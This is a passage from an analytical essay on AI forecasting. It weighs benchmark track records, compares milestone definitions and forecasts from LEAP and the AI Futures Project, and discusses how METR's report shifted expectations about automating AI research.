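People can check forecasts about benchmarks within months. Forecasts about hiring or economic growth may take years to check, and may still be disputed then because other causes affect the result. Forecasters' skill is therefore easiest to measure on benchmarks, which are the least informative evidence about real work. An excellent record on benchmarks is some reason to trust a person's judgement about jobs, but a much weaker one than an equally long record on jobs would be.

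Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, correctly described text predictors turning into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves, and then into agents. But it was mostly wrong about politics, geopolitics and culture. *AI 2027* has had a similar problem. It was close in forecasting that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the leading American company's, but China's government has apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

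Even a good record on many questions may provide little evidence if the errors are correlated. If AI improves unexpectedly fast for a year, forecasts about mathematics, programming and science will all be too low. Fifty questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. Todd's comparison is therefore good evidence that superforecasters expected too little progress in this period, but weak evidence that they will do so in the next one.

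### Where fast and slow forecasters disagree

Forecasters often use "timelines" to mean the time until different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz distinguishes several, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until it affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

| Event | What it requires | Forecast |
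|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lose its human programmers than AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median in April: mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | AI Futures Project in November: likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project in November: 35–65% before 2028 |
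| AGI, as LEAP defines it | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts in spring 2026: about 2050, if before 2100 |
| AGI, in the essay on indicators | AI can cost-effectively replace people in over 95% of economic activity | Early 2025: hard to imagine before the end of 2028 |

Some disagreements come from differing definitions. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could agree with him that AI has changed little so far.

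But definitions can't explain most of the gap between LEAP's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The AI Futures Project's milestone is harder to reach, because AI must beat the top experts rather than a 90th-percentile professional, yet the project expects it about two decades sooner. The conditions attached to the forecasts explain a little of the gap. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically possible, while LEAP's panellists may expect wars, laws or deliberate pauses. LEAP also counts AGI as achieved only once most of the panel agrees that it exists.

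New evidence accounts for some of the remaining gap. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of METR's report, which came out months after LEAP's survey. If the report moved the experts' forecast by the same three years, it would still be around 2047. Most of the gap must therefore come from how much weight people give to the same trends. Someone who thinks the present rate of improvement will continue or accelerate will reach much earlier dates than someone who expects obstacles that benchmarks don't measure to slow it.

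Naam and the AI Futures Project rely on different evidence. Naam used figures on work inside OpenAI and Google, and very little from Anthropic because it hadn't published data of the same detail and quality. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on Anthropic's staff surveys and on METR's assessment of the company. If Anthropic is unusually far ahead at using AI for research, both could be right about the companies they studied.

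They also emphasise different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon is hours or days. Naam estimates 80% horizons of nine and 16 minutes inside the companies. These figures are compatible because they describe different tasks at different standards of reliability. The forecasters disagree about which tasks matter most for speeding up research, and whether progress on the easy-to-check ones will spread to the rest.

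People who largely agree about the evidence differ much less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He says he barely changed his mind after METR's report because AI companies had already been describing much the same thing, and he thinks people who made large changes should have made them months earlier. How much forecasters change their views after a report is therefore a poor guide to how much weight they give the report, unless we also know what they believed before.

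The same report can also shift a forecaster's views by different amounts on different questions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. An explosion needs a loop in which better models do more of the research, that extra work speeds up research as a whole, and faster research produces better models.

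Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the first link. They strengthen the second less, because research that has doubled in speed without running short of computing power could still run short later. The evidence for the third link depends on what caused the acceleration. If AI did little of the extra research, ordinary effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would mean that improving AI is easier than he had thought. So even someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should become more confident in the third link.
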